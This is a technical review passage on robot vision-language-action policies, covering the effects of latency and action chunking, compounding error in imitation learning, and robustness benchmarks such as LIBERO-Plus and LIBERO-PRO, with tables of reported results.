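| Error in commands | Delay of 3 steps | 6 steps | 21 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,159 | 6,027 | 5,774 | 3,903 |
| 5% | 7,121 | 5,400 | 4,779 | 4,517 |
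| 10% | 6,459 | 4,377 | 2,518 | 3,641 |
| 20% | 4,929 | 3,192 | 1,776 | 1,301 |

Lengthening the delay from 6 steps to 21 reduced the return by 4% without noise and by 44% with 20% noise. The worst combination of delay and noise had a return of 1,301, which is 16% of the best. The researchers trained a separate policy for each combination, so each policy had adapted to its delay and noise. A policy used under the same conditions without that training would probably do worse.

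The individual figures are erratic. With 10% noise, for example, the return was higher at 24 steps than at 21, and without noise it dropped suddenly at 24. The fall between 3 and 6 steps without noise must come from the difficulty of learning, since an ideal policy would lose no return. A delay of 24 steps is 1.2 seconds, which is longer than most robots face.

### Action chunks

Many VLAs take longer to compute a movement than the time between the robot's motor commands. At 50 commands a second, a robot needs one every 20 milliseconds. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that π0.5, a successor to π0, took 76 milliseconds to compute its actions, plus 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay. The policy therefore predicts a sequence of actions at once, called a chunk. A π0.5 chunk contains 50 actions, or one second of movement, and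 the robot usually carries out about half of them before switching to a new chunk.

In synchronous execution, the robot carries out its actions, stops, takes an image, waits for the next chunk of actions and moves again. It ignores new images while it moves. If it carries out 25 actions from each chunk, the last one relies on an image almost half a second old, even if the chunk is computed instantly.

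To avoid the pauses without overlapping the two jobs, the computer would have to finish within a single control step, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes as practically unattainable. Hardware and software have since come close. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that optimised software runs π0.5 in under 18 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an H100, a data-centre chip. That leaves 2 milliseconds for network delay, and most robots don't have such a chip nearby.

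Asynchronous execution computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. In the simplest version, usually called naive, the robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready and skips the actions whose time has passed. The arm moves without pausing, but the new chunk is based on where the arm was when the camera took the image. The two chunks may also follow different plans. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it under, so switching halfway makes the arm jerk from one path to the other.

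A delay between seeing and acting can lower success even when nothing but the robot moves. Agouzoul tested SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on the LIBERO tasks, where objects stay still until the robot touches them. Under naive asynchronous execution, the success rate fell from about 61% with no delay to 10–12% with a 20-step delay.

### Success on moving objects

Wen and colleagues measured how latency affects a simulated robot arm's performance on tasks with moving targets. The arm had to drop a packet into a moving basket, set a bowl on a moving plate, pick a bowl off a moving cabinet, or pull open a drawer while the cabinet moved. They tested three VLAs at latencies of up to 250 milliseconds, with 200 attempts in each condition.

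With synchronous execution and nearly stationary targets, 200 milliseconds of latency changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. When the plate moved at 0.1 metres a second, half the speed of the example belt, 100 milliseconds of latency reduced the success rate for setting down the bowl from 71.5% to 40.5%. The success rate for picking up the bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

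Old observations do the most harm in precise tasks. The plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, and the bowl has to land in a zone 3 centimetres wide. The packet has more room, because it can land anywhere in the 12.2-centimetre opening of the basket. Pauses matter most when the arm has to keep up with a moving target. The policies had learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, so they moved at about the same speed however fast the target moved. Pausing for 200 milliseconds between chunks reduced π0.5's average approach speed by 34%, and the arm fell behind the basket.

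Wen and colleagues found that latency acts much like a faster target. To estimate success at speed v, they look up the success rate without latency at speed λv, where

λ = 1 + a (g − g₀) / g₀ + b p

Here g is the average age of the observation behind each action, g₀ is that age without latency, and p is the number of steps the robot pauses for each step it moves. The coefficients a and b are fitted separately for each task and policy. For π0.5 setting down the bowl, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. A latency of 100 milliseconds doubles the average age from two steps to four, and the robot pauses for two steps after every five actions. This gives λ ≈ 1.46, so a plate moving at 0.1 metres a second is about as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 metres a second without latency. For the drawer, a is close to zero and b is 1.41, so almost all the harm comes from pauses.

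The formula's predictions of π0.5's success rate were typically off by 5.7 percentage points at latencies left out of the fit. It works less well for another model, GR00T N1.7, which often failed on targets that started in unfamiliar places, even when they were nearly stationary.

Asynchronous execution removes the pauses. At a latency of 200 milliseconds and a speed of 0.1 metres a second, it raised π0.5's success rate at dropping the packet into the basket from 48.5% to 81.5%. GR00T N1.7's rate rose only from 30% to 32%.

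Asynchronous execution can also supply newer observations if the computer starts on the next chunk as soon as it finishes the last. At a latency of 50 milliseconds, the robot gets a new chunk at every step and acts on observations that are 50 milliseconds old on average. A robot with no latency that looks only once every five actions acts on observations that are 100 milliseconds old on average. With the plate moving at 0.125 metres a second, the robot with no latency succeeded 51.5% of the time, while the one that looked at every step succeeded 70.0% of the time. The difference in observation age nearly disappears at a latency of 200 milliseconds, when the averages are 275 and 300 milliseconds. At that latency, asynchronous execution did not reliably restore success at setting down or picking up the bowl.

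These policies had never trained on moving objects, which may have exaggerated the losses, so Wen and colleagues also tested DynamicVLA, a model trained on moving objects, in a different simulator. When the task was to pick up a moving can, a latency of 240 milliseconds with synchronous execution lowered the can's speed at which the model succeeded half the time from 8.0 to 4.7 centimetres a second. In a small test on a real arm, with five attempts in each condition, the arm never failed with stationary objects. When a small bag moved at 2 centimetres a second, the arm succeeded three times in five at a latency of 267 milliseconds and never at 467.

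### Repairs for asynchronous execution

Real-time chunking, the method of Black and colleagues, removes the jerks between chunks. If computing a new chunk takes six time steps, the robot meanwhile carries out six more actions from the old one, so the algorithm fixes the first six actions of the new chunk to match them. It then generates the rest to follow smoothly, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph.

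At each step of flow matching, the algorithm estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and adjusts the direction to reduce the difference. The fixed actions count fully, later actions that overlap with the old chunk count progressively less, and those beyond its end don't count. The method works without new training, but it raised π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

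Black and colleagues tested their method for 28 hours on two-armed robots that struck matches, plugged in cables, folded laundry, made a bed and moved dishes. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of latency did not slow the method, but it steadily slowed synchronous execution. At the longer latencies, two methods that averaged overlapping action chunks shook the robot badly enough to trigger its protective stop. None of the tasks involved an object that moved by itself, so the results show that a robot can move smoothly despite long delays, but not that it can respond to a changing scene.

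*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the robot's own movement. It adds the pending movements to the arm's current position to calculate where the arm will be when the new chunk starts, then gives the policy this future position and the latest image. This is a compact version of adding pending actions to the state. Tang and colleagues found that existing VLAs made little use of the position input, so they fine-tuned the models on examples that pair one image with several later positions and the actions that followed each.

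π0.5 then played table tennis against a person. It returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH, and none with synchronous execution, naive asynchronous execution or real-time chunking. Part of the advantage is speed, because VLASH adds no computing time. On the type of graphics card used in the experiment, π0.5 took 29 milliseconds with VLASH and 50 with real-time chunking. VLASH's training may also have taught the policy to anticipate the ball's typical flight, since it pairs each image with actions from a moment later.

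*FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the wait for the first action. A flow-matching policy typically refines a whole chunk of actions in ten steps before it sends anything to the robot. Lu and colleagues found that the earliest actions need less refinement, because the robot's present position largely determines them. With their schedule, the policy finishes the first action after one step and sends it to the robot while still refining the later ones.

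They also calculated the average time a robot takes to react to an event at a random moment, such as someone knocking a cup. If computing takes L and carrying out the chosen actions takes D, the average is 1.5L + 0.5D for synchronous execution and L + 0.5D for asynchronous execution. The table gives these averages for π0.5 and another VLA, based on computing times measured on a fast graphics card (the RTX 4090) and a cheaper one (the RTX 4060).

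| Average reaction time | π0.5, fast card | π0.5, cheaper card | X-VLA, cheaper card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 170 ms | 622 ms | 799 ms |
| Asynchronous | 130 ms | 470 ms | 600 ms |
| FASTER | 112 ms | 372 ms | 229 ms |

X-VLA gains the most because the refinement steps that FASTER skips take up more of its time. In 112 milliseconds, a cup on the example belt moves 2.2 centimetres, still slightly more than the gripper's margin.

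Tang and colleagues report a much larger improvement on an H100, with the worst-case delay falling from 546 to 46 milliseconds. Most of the improvement comes from taking images more often. Their synchronous robot carries out 25 actions, which take half a second, before it takes another image. If it took an image after every two actions, its worst-case delay would be 86 milliseconds, though it would stand still for more than a third of the time. Both groups' calculations also leave out delays from the camera and the motors.

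Another repair, A2C2, adds a small network that looks at the newest image at every control step and adjusts the next action in the old chunk. This takes about 7 milliseconds. Agouzoul compared A2C2 with VLASH and two versions of real-time chunking, using the same base policies. In simulated games of throwing, catching and balancing, A2C2 solved over 90% of tasks at a delay of eight steps, while naive execution solved fewer than 40%.

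On LIBERO, the original real-time chunking had the highest success rate without delay, at about 75%, but fell to about 20% at a delay of 20 steps. A2C2 fell from about 70% to 58%. VLASH stayed near 55%, but Agouzoul followed its published code, which supplies the robot's true future position, while a real robot would have to estimate it. The test also favours A2C2 somewhat, because its small network always received images with no camera delay.

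### Larger models and quicker ones

A larger model may recognise more objects and follow more instructions, but it takes longer to compute. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) measures computing time for four sizes of the component that interprets images and instructions. The component takes 53 milliseconds at the smallest size and 193 at the largest, and the rest of the system adds 50 at every size. A robot that waits for all the computation to finish before acting is therefore delayed by 103 to 243 milliseconds, during which a cup on the belt moves 2.1 to 4.9 centimetres.

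DASH avoids most of this wait by running the large component in the background while a small, fast one produces the actions. At first, the split model did slightly worse than one that waited, because the small component had trained on current information but now received old information. Training it on the delays it would meet in use raised success by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points on a set of 50 simulated tasks. General-purpose language models can take much longer to issue a command, so a similar split matters more for them.

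Wen and colleagues simulated π0.5 setting the bowl on a plate that moved at 0.075 metres a second, using the best execution method for each computer. The same model succeeded 95.0% of the time with a fast graphics card nearby, 84.5% with a small computer on the robot and 41.5% with a distant server. A larger model that could run only on the distant server would have to make up more than 50 percentage points before it was worth using for this task. The extra wait would hardly matter for a task in which nothing moves.

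### When the surroundings change unpredictably

*F2F-AP* (2026) corrects for object movement by predicting it and constructing the observation the robot would have when its next actions begin. The policy then receives a predicted scene as well as a predicted arm position.

The prediction fails if the belt stops just after the camera takes an image. With a latency of 200 milliseconds, the arm still aims 4 centimetres ahead of the cup's position in the image and misses. The image contains no information about the stop, so the model could not predict it even if it were larger or trained for longer.

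Real-time chunking does not help here either, because it commits the robot to the pending actions and pulls the next ones towards the old plan. VLASH accounts for the arm's movement but not the belt's, and its estimate of the arm's position is wrong if something blocks the arm. FASTER and A2C2 still help because they let new information affect the movement sooner. *RAVEL* (2026) likewise finds that both faster computing and more recent images improve performance on moving objects when the simulator keeps running during the computation.

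Reducing the total latency to 50 milliseconds would cut the error after a sudden stop to 1 centimetre, within the gripper's margin. Slowing the belt to 0.05 metres a second would do the same without a faster computer, but the arm would pack cups at a quarter of the rate if their spacing stayed the same.

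## Small errors that add up over a task

A movement that is late or slightly off also changes what the camera shows next. Suppose the gripper closes too far to the left and tips a cup over instead of lifting it. The people who recorded the demonstrations rarely tipped a cup, so the policy has few examples of what to do, and its next movement is more likely to be wrong than its last. That movement may wedge the cup against its neighbour, which is even rarer in the recordings. The policy's own errors create these unfamiliar situations, even though nobody has moved the camera or changed the cups.

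Small errors that add up over a task are called compounding error. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) gives this as the reason why vision-language-action models (VLAs) trained by imitation easily succeed at a task some of the time but are hard to make reliable.

### The cost of copying a teacher

The best-known result on compounding error comes from Ross and Bagnell, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it. A task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the teacher gets into, the learner chooses a different action from the teacher's with probability ε. If J is the expected total cost of an attempt, then

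J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the learner is following the teacher's path, where training has kept its error rate down to ε. The chance that it makes a mistake somewhere in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After that mistake, it may be in situations that the demonstrations never covered, where nothing limits its error rate. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which adds up to at most T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

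If an arm makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, and each mistake spoils only its own step, it loses an average of 0.1 steps in a 100-step attempt. If the first mistake spoils everything after it, the arm loses 4.9 steps. In a 200-step attempt it loses 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. The formula's limits of 10 and 40 are about twice as high because it counts even a late mistake as spoiling the whole task. Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems the loss does grow with the square of the length.

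Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Song and colleagues later compared with RL on simulated walking robots. DAgger first trains a policy by ordinary imitation. That policy then controls the machine while the teacher supplies the action they would have taken in each situation. The algorithm adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats. After a few rounds the dataset includes examples of tipped cups, because the early policies tipped them. Finally, the engineer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

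If ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, the bound becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher needs three extra steps to stand a tipped cup up again, u is 3. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit is then 0.3 extra steps for a task of 100 steps and 0.6 for one of 200. DAgger's guarantee adds a constant to this limit that does not grow with T.

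This growth is linear only if u stays small. If the policy cannot undo a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. The two error rates also measure different things. A DAgger policy has to learn to handle tipped and wedged cups as well as upright ones, so its ε may be higher than that of a policy tested only on the teacher's path.

### When the quadratic bound is too pessimistic

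The square makes long tasks look almost hopeless without corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain copying can do much better if training maximises the log-probability of the teacher's actions, as many policies' training already does. For a teacher who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's shortfall in reward is at most

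8R × ln(2N / δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, N is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. The task's length does not appear. With a million candidates, 1,400 demonstrations and one point for a finished task, the shortfall is at most 0.1 points at 95% confidence, whether the task has 20 steps or 2,000. If every step can earn a point, R grows with the length and so does the shortfall, but only in proportion.

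The older argument adds up the chance of a mistake at each step, then multiplies the sum by the damage a mistake can do. Foster and colleagues instead consider whole attempts. Learner and teacher follow the same path until they first differ, so the chance that an attempt contains any difference is the same whichever of them is in control. The learner's shortfall cannot exceed R times that chance, which log-probability training limits directly. This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who took the per-step error rate as given, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how much loss remains after a certain number of demonstrations.

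This result depends on conditions that robots often don't meet. One of the candidate policies must match the teacher exactly, which is impossible if the teacher knows which cups are full and the camera doesn't show it. The same network must also control every step, as it usually does, because the quadratic growth can return with a separate policy for each step. Quadratic growth can also return when every step earns a reward and the teacher varies at random, as people do when they grasp a cup sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim.

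Foster and colleagues prove that, where the conditions hold, DAgger cannot improve on plain copying for some classes of policies. They still expect corrections to help in practice, for reasons that the theory's assumptions leave out.

### Why continuous movements can be worse

In both arguments, an action is either right or wrong. That suits a video game with a few buttons, but a gripper's position never exactly matches the teacher's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner with n examples comes within about 1/n of the teacher's action but is still counted wrong every time. For movements, the important question is whether small errors fade or grow.

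Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors in copying a teacher can grow even in a stable system, where the effect of any nudge shrinks exponentially with time. Their construction has two possible worlds, each with its own teacher. Both worlds are stable if left alone, and each teacher keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are too few to show which world the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would not copy either teacher. Any smooth policy that copies well, whether it has no randomness or adds the same amount everywhere, therefore destabilises one of the worlds, and its small errors grow there.

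In that construction, the error grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. If the arm's position error grew by 5% at every step, an error of a tenth of a millimetre would reach 1.3 centimetres after 100 steps. It would exceed the gripper's 2-centimetre margin after 109 steps, or just over two seconds at 50 commands a second. For systems that are already unstable, such as the falling pole, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth.

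The proof for stable systems does not cover policies that execute actions in chunks, and it may not cover diffusion policies, whose randomness varies from one situation to another. Demonstrations also help if they are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path. In a simulation of the difficult system, a policy trained on squared error drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved the diffusion policy further. Sending no commands eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settles by itself. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on this work by studying action chunks and demonstrations that deliberately explore.

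Researchers don't yet know how often real tasks resemble this construction. When Foster and colleagues copied a simulated two-legged walker, whose actions are also continuous, the loss did not grow with the length of the walk. Exponential growth is possible even when training error is low, but it should not be expected of every copied policy.

### Twenty steps with and without a second try

Retrying failed steps can greatly increase how often a robot finishes a task. Suppose packing a crate takes 20 steps and a robot arm succeeds at each with probability 0.95. If one failed step ends the attempt, the arm completes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of attempts. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the probability of failing a step drops to 0.05², or 0.25%, and the arm completes 0.9975²⁰, or 95%, of attempts.

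| Success per try | 20 steps, no retry | 20 steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 98% | 67% | 99% |

If each crate takes 20 steps, a robot arm that succeeds at 90% of tries and can recover from failures finishes more crates than one that succeeds at 98% and cannot recover. To finish 95% of crates without retries, the second arm would need to succeed at 99.74% of its steps.

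The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, that the arm detects each failure, and that a failure leaves the scene no harder than before. Compounding error breaks the last assumption. If a failed try knocks the cup on its side and the second try then works only half the time, an arm that succeeds on 95% of first tries at each step finishes 60% of crates instead of 95%. Training on recoveries raises the second try's success rate.

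Tries are not independent when the cause of the first failure is still present on the second. If half of all failures have a lasting cause, such as a bent camera mount, and the other half allow a second try with the usual chance of success, the arm finishes 59% of crates. In the extreme case, the arm succeeds at every step on 19 days out of 20 and fails at every step on the other day. Its average success rate per step is still 95%, but it finishes 95% of crates without retries, and adding retries doesn't raise that rate.

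Real robots show some of this clustering. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tests robot policies on a real arm that moves objects between bins. It treats the operations within an episode as correlated because they share the starting layout, the lighting and the state of the policy. Multiplying per-step success rates can therefore overestimate or underestimate the success rate for the whole task, so measuring that rate directly gives better evidence.

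Retries also take time. On the example belt, a three-second retry needs another 60 centimetres of belt within the arm's reach.

### Practice and correction on real robots

Physical Intelligence trained π∗0.6, a VLA, on its own attempts and on human corrections, using a method called Recap (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). The robot first learns a task from demonstrations and then attempts it repeatedly. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong and steers it back, a form of DAgger.

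Copying its own attempts would teach the robot to repeat its mistakes. A second network, the value function, therefore learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. Comparing its predictions before and after an action shows whether the action helped. Actions whose gain exceeds a threshold are labeled "positive", and the rest "negative". The policy trains on all the data with the label as an extra input, and engineers set that input to "positive" when the robot is working.

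The value function, which predicts the time to success, helps trace a failure to its cause. If a robot grips an espresso machine's portafilter (the handled basket for the coffee) at a bad angle, it may fail only later, when it tries to insert the portafilter. But the predicted time can already increase at the grasp, where the error occurred.

The method always counts an operator's corrections as positive, which assumes that the operator corrects well. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, because taking over disrupts the movement, operators vary in quality, and corrections do little for speed. They also start each round of training from the original pretrained model, because this avoided drift across rounds.

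They measured the effect of two rounds of practice on three tasks in detail.

| Task | Attempts in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | Success above 90% after one round; 50% more items an hour after two |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with | Twice as many boxes an hour; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Folding a shirt with its collar up, from a difficult start | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

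Adding the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour and cut failures by about half on espresso making and a wider range of laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. These are strong results for tasks that involve liquids, cloth and cardboard. Two of the three rows also show that a policy can improve from practice without corrections.

A policy can raise its success rate by making fewer mistakes or by recovering from more of them, and the experiments do not separate the two. Most failures at box assembly came from running out of time, so how long a recovery takes also matters.

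π∗0.6 needed a separately tuned version for each task. Its successor π0.7 is one general model, and according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company reports that it matches those specialists at laundry, espresso and boxes. Others have taken up the method as well. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Recap to humanoid robots for shops and likewise gives every human correction a positive label.

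### Measuring recovery

A success rate does not measure how often a robot recovers from errors. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) presents a 27-billion-parameter model that predicts video and robot actions together. Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 episodes on RoboLab-120, a set of robot tasks, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. The announcement does not give the share of episodes in which Praxis-1 dropped an object and still finished the task, so its lead could come from dropping fewer objects, picking more of them up again, or both.

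Arkhangelskiy's test partly distinguishes delays from permanent failures. It records how long each item takes to reach the other bin. If the arm drops an item and then retrieves it, the recorded time is longer. The time counts as infinite if the item leaves the workspace or is still on the table at the end, or if the robot triggers a safety stop. A curve of the share of items delivered by each moment shows both speed and permanent failures.

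Arkhangelskiy ran four policies on spoons, towels, scissors and batteries, and had people steer the same arm by remote control for comparison. The best policy took about seven times as long per item as the people did, with permanent failures counted as 240 seconds. That figure includes slow movements as well as repeated tries, so it does not measure only the time spent on recovery. Still, a policy that eventually delivers an item can be far too slow for a moving belt.

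### Failures that allow no second try

Some mistakes end the task however good the policy is at recovering. A robot arm can stand a tipped plastic cup upright again, but it can't repair a broken glass. A humanoid that falls may damage itself or hurt someone before it can get up. Amin and colleagues count an espresso attempt as failed if the robot spills the coffee or drops the portafilter.

Telling a model that an object is fragile does not prevent this. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports a November 2026 experiment in which the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose AI models control a simulated humanoid. Seven of the nine broke a dish at least once, although the instructions described it as fragile.

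For such steps, accuracy per try matters again. If each of the 20 steps has a 0.5% chance of breaking a glass, nearly one attempt in ten will break one, and retrying can't lower that rate. Keeping breakage to one attempt in a thousand would require a chance of about one in 20,000 per step. Replacing the glasses with plastic cups would let the arm retry after most of those failures.

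## Conditions that differ from the training data

A robot arm can fail on its first movement, before errors accumulate, if the lighting, the position of a crate or the camera mounting has changed since training. Such a departure from the training conditions is called distribution shift. A policy's own mistakes can also cause it, but this section covers external changes.

### What changes and what stays the same

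Training data can be described by the probability p(o, a) that observation o occurs and that a is the right action. This is the product of two parts:

p(o, a) = p(o) × p(a | o)

Here p(o) is how often each observation occurs, and p(a | o) is which action is right given that observation. In covariate shift, only p(o) changes. For example, new lamps may make every cup look yellow in the camera image, but the arm should move as before. In concept shift, p(a | o) changes. If the gripper's pads have worn smooth, the cup looks the same but the gripper has to squeeze harder.

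Moving the crate to the other side of the belt is also covariate shift, because the camera shows the crate and the right action still follows from the image. It is a harder test than new lamps, because an arm that only repeats a recorded movement still fills the crate under new lamps but drops its cups on the floor once the crate has moved.

The remedies also differ. A policy can learn to ignore colour by training on images taken under many kinds of light. Images won't reveal that the pads are smooth, so the policy has to detect the cup slipping, or an engineer has to replace the pads.

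### Learning the wrong cue

A policy has learned a shortcut when it relies on a cue that accompanies the right action in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if a robot learns to drop objects into a crate that stood in the same place in every recording, the rule "swing 40 centimetres left and let go" fits the data as well as "find the crate and let go above it". The first rule may be easier to learn, but it fails when the crate is moved.

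Causal confusion occurs when a policy mistakes an effect of an action for its cause. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a policy that learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the policy learns to brake when the light is on instead of when someone steps into the road.

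Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, including five 30-frame stretches of braking. A policy that brakes whenever the light is already on differs from the driver in only ten frames, the first of each stretch and the first after it. It matches 99% of the recording and would do about as well on new recordings of the same driver. On the road, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes.

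The policy drives better with the dashboard covered, even though it has less information. De Haan and colleagues found the same effect in simulated control tasks and video games, where adding the previous action to the observation made imitation worse. A record of recent actions therefore helps a policy cope with delay but can also give it a shortcut. To address this, De Haan and colleagues train a policy that can work with different subsets of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting the policy act or by asking an expert.

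### LIBERO-Plus

The usual test in LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks, hardly checks whether policies rely on shortcuts. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions too small to notice. A policy could score above 90% by repeating what it had memorised.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change to these tasks and tested ten VLAs. The table shows the results for π0 and for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate version of the open-source model OpenVLA.

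| Change | What varied | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera | Distance, position and direction of the main camera | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles at the start | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Instruction | Longer or less direct wording | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | Textures of walls and surfaces | 78.5% | 92.4% |
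| Image noise | Blur and similar damage | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a target in a new place | 70.4% | 77.1% |

Several models that succeeded about 95% of the time fell below 30% when the camera or the starting pose changed. Some of these changes were large, since the camera could move 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its usual distance, though Fei and colleagues call them modest. They turned the changes into a benchmark of 10,030 test cases, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often four of the models succeeded.

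*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller changes, and only to the robot and its setup. The mildest, such as twisting the main camera by 2 degrees or shifting the robot's base by 1 centimetre, lowered the average success of eight models only from 93.2% to 91.4%. The next level, which included changes of 5 degrees and 2 centimetres, lowered it to 84.5%, and the harshest, with 25 degrees and 15 centimetres, lowered it to 50.9%. Current models therefore tolerate a light knock to the camera, but they fail much more often if it is carelessly reinstalled.

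Fei and colleagues then tested which cues the models relied on. When they blacked out the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts by using the camera on the robot's wrist. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero. The wrist camera's close-up view helps explain why new lighting did little harm to models that had it. Among layout changes, adding unfamiliar objects hardly affected several models, but moving the target sharply reduced success, which suggests that the models had partly memorised where to reach.

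With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as with the original one on a group of tasks that involved picking up a named object, but much worse on long tasks. When the researchers replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in the instruction, success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task. Rewording an instruction without changing the task doesn't show whether a model is ignoring the words, because it can still succeed if it is.

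Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found that two changes together did more harm than their separate effects would predict. For example, if moving the camera preserves 60% of successes and image noise preserves 80%, the two together would preserve 48% if their effects were independent. Scores for one change at a time therefore overstate how well the model copes with combined changes, such as a new site with both different lamps and a different camera mount.

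### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues concentrated on changes that make a memorised movement fail. They moved objects to new positions and assigned different tasks in familiar scenes, and they also varied the objects' appearance, the surroundings and the wording of the instruction. They report that OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all scored above 90% on the standard test, but that performance nearly collapsed when the objects were moved or the task was changed. With the objects moved, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one of the four groups of tasks, while the other two models scored 0% on that group.

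They also gradually moved an object away from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once it had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 kept succeeding until about 0.4. The arm kept reaching towards where the object had been in the demonstrations.

Further tests distinguished memory from skill. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of soup there instead, it picked up the soup. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was a string of random letters. In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction.

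The test with a moved object is fairer and gives stronger evidence than the one with a string of random letters, because a correct action exists and the camera shows what it is. No action is correct for random letters, so carrying out the usual task might be a sensible guess.

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO can give opposite impressions of the same model. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier results for π0.5. The model succeeded in 96.9% of attempts on standard LIBERO and 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus, but on LIBERO-PRO it succeeded in only 20.8% with swapped object positions and 0.75% with a new task in a familiar scene. Its LIBERO-PRO average of 53.3% over four kinds of change implies an average of about 96% on the other two, reworded instructions and restyled objects. π0.5 is robust to changes that don't require a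 different movement from the one it learned.

Tang and colleagues compared it with a general reasoning model of 27 billion parameters, which they had trained with RL in simulation. The reasoning model takes images as input, reasons in text and outputs the gripper's next position. It did worse on standard LIBERO, at 74.4%, but still scored 57.4% on new tasks and 57.5% with swapped positions. They suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about the task instead of imitating demonstrations. However, the two models also differ in size and prior training, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

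Narrow fine-tuning may explain part of π0.5's collapse. The version in these tests had been fine-tuned on LIBERO's demonstrations. Another version, trained on a large collection of real-robot recordings, came much closer to the reasoning model on RoboLab-120, scoring 28.0% against 37.3%.

### Scores in late 2026

Success on LIBERO-Plus has risen quickly. The table covers models that had no extra training on its changes.

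| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 15.6% |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2% | 68.4% | 53.5% | 69.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 69.6% |
| X-VLA | 23.4% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 71.4% |
| FlowMem | 88.4% | 36.6% | 90.2% | 77.3% |
| SimpleMemVLA | 76.9% | 68.4% | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 80.0% |
| π0.5 | 75.4% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 85.7% |

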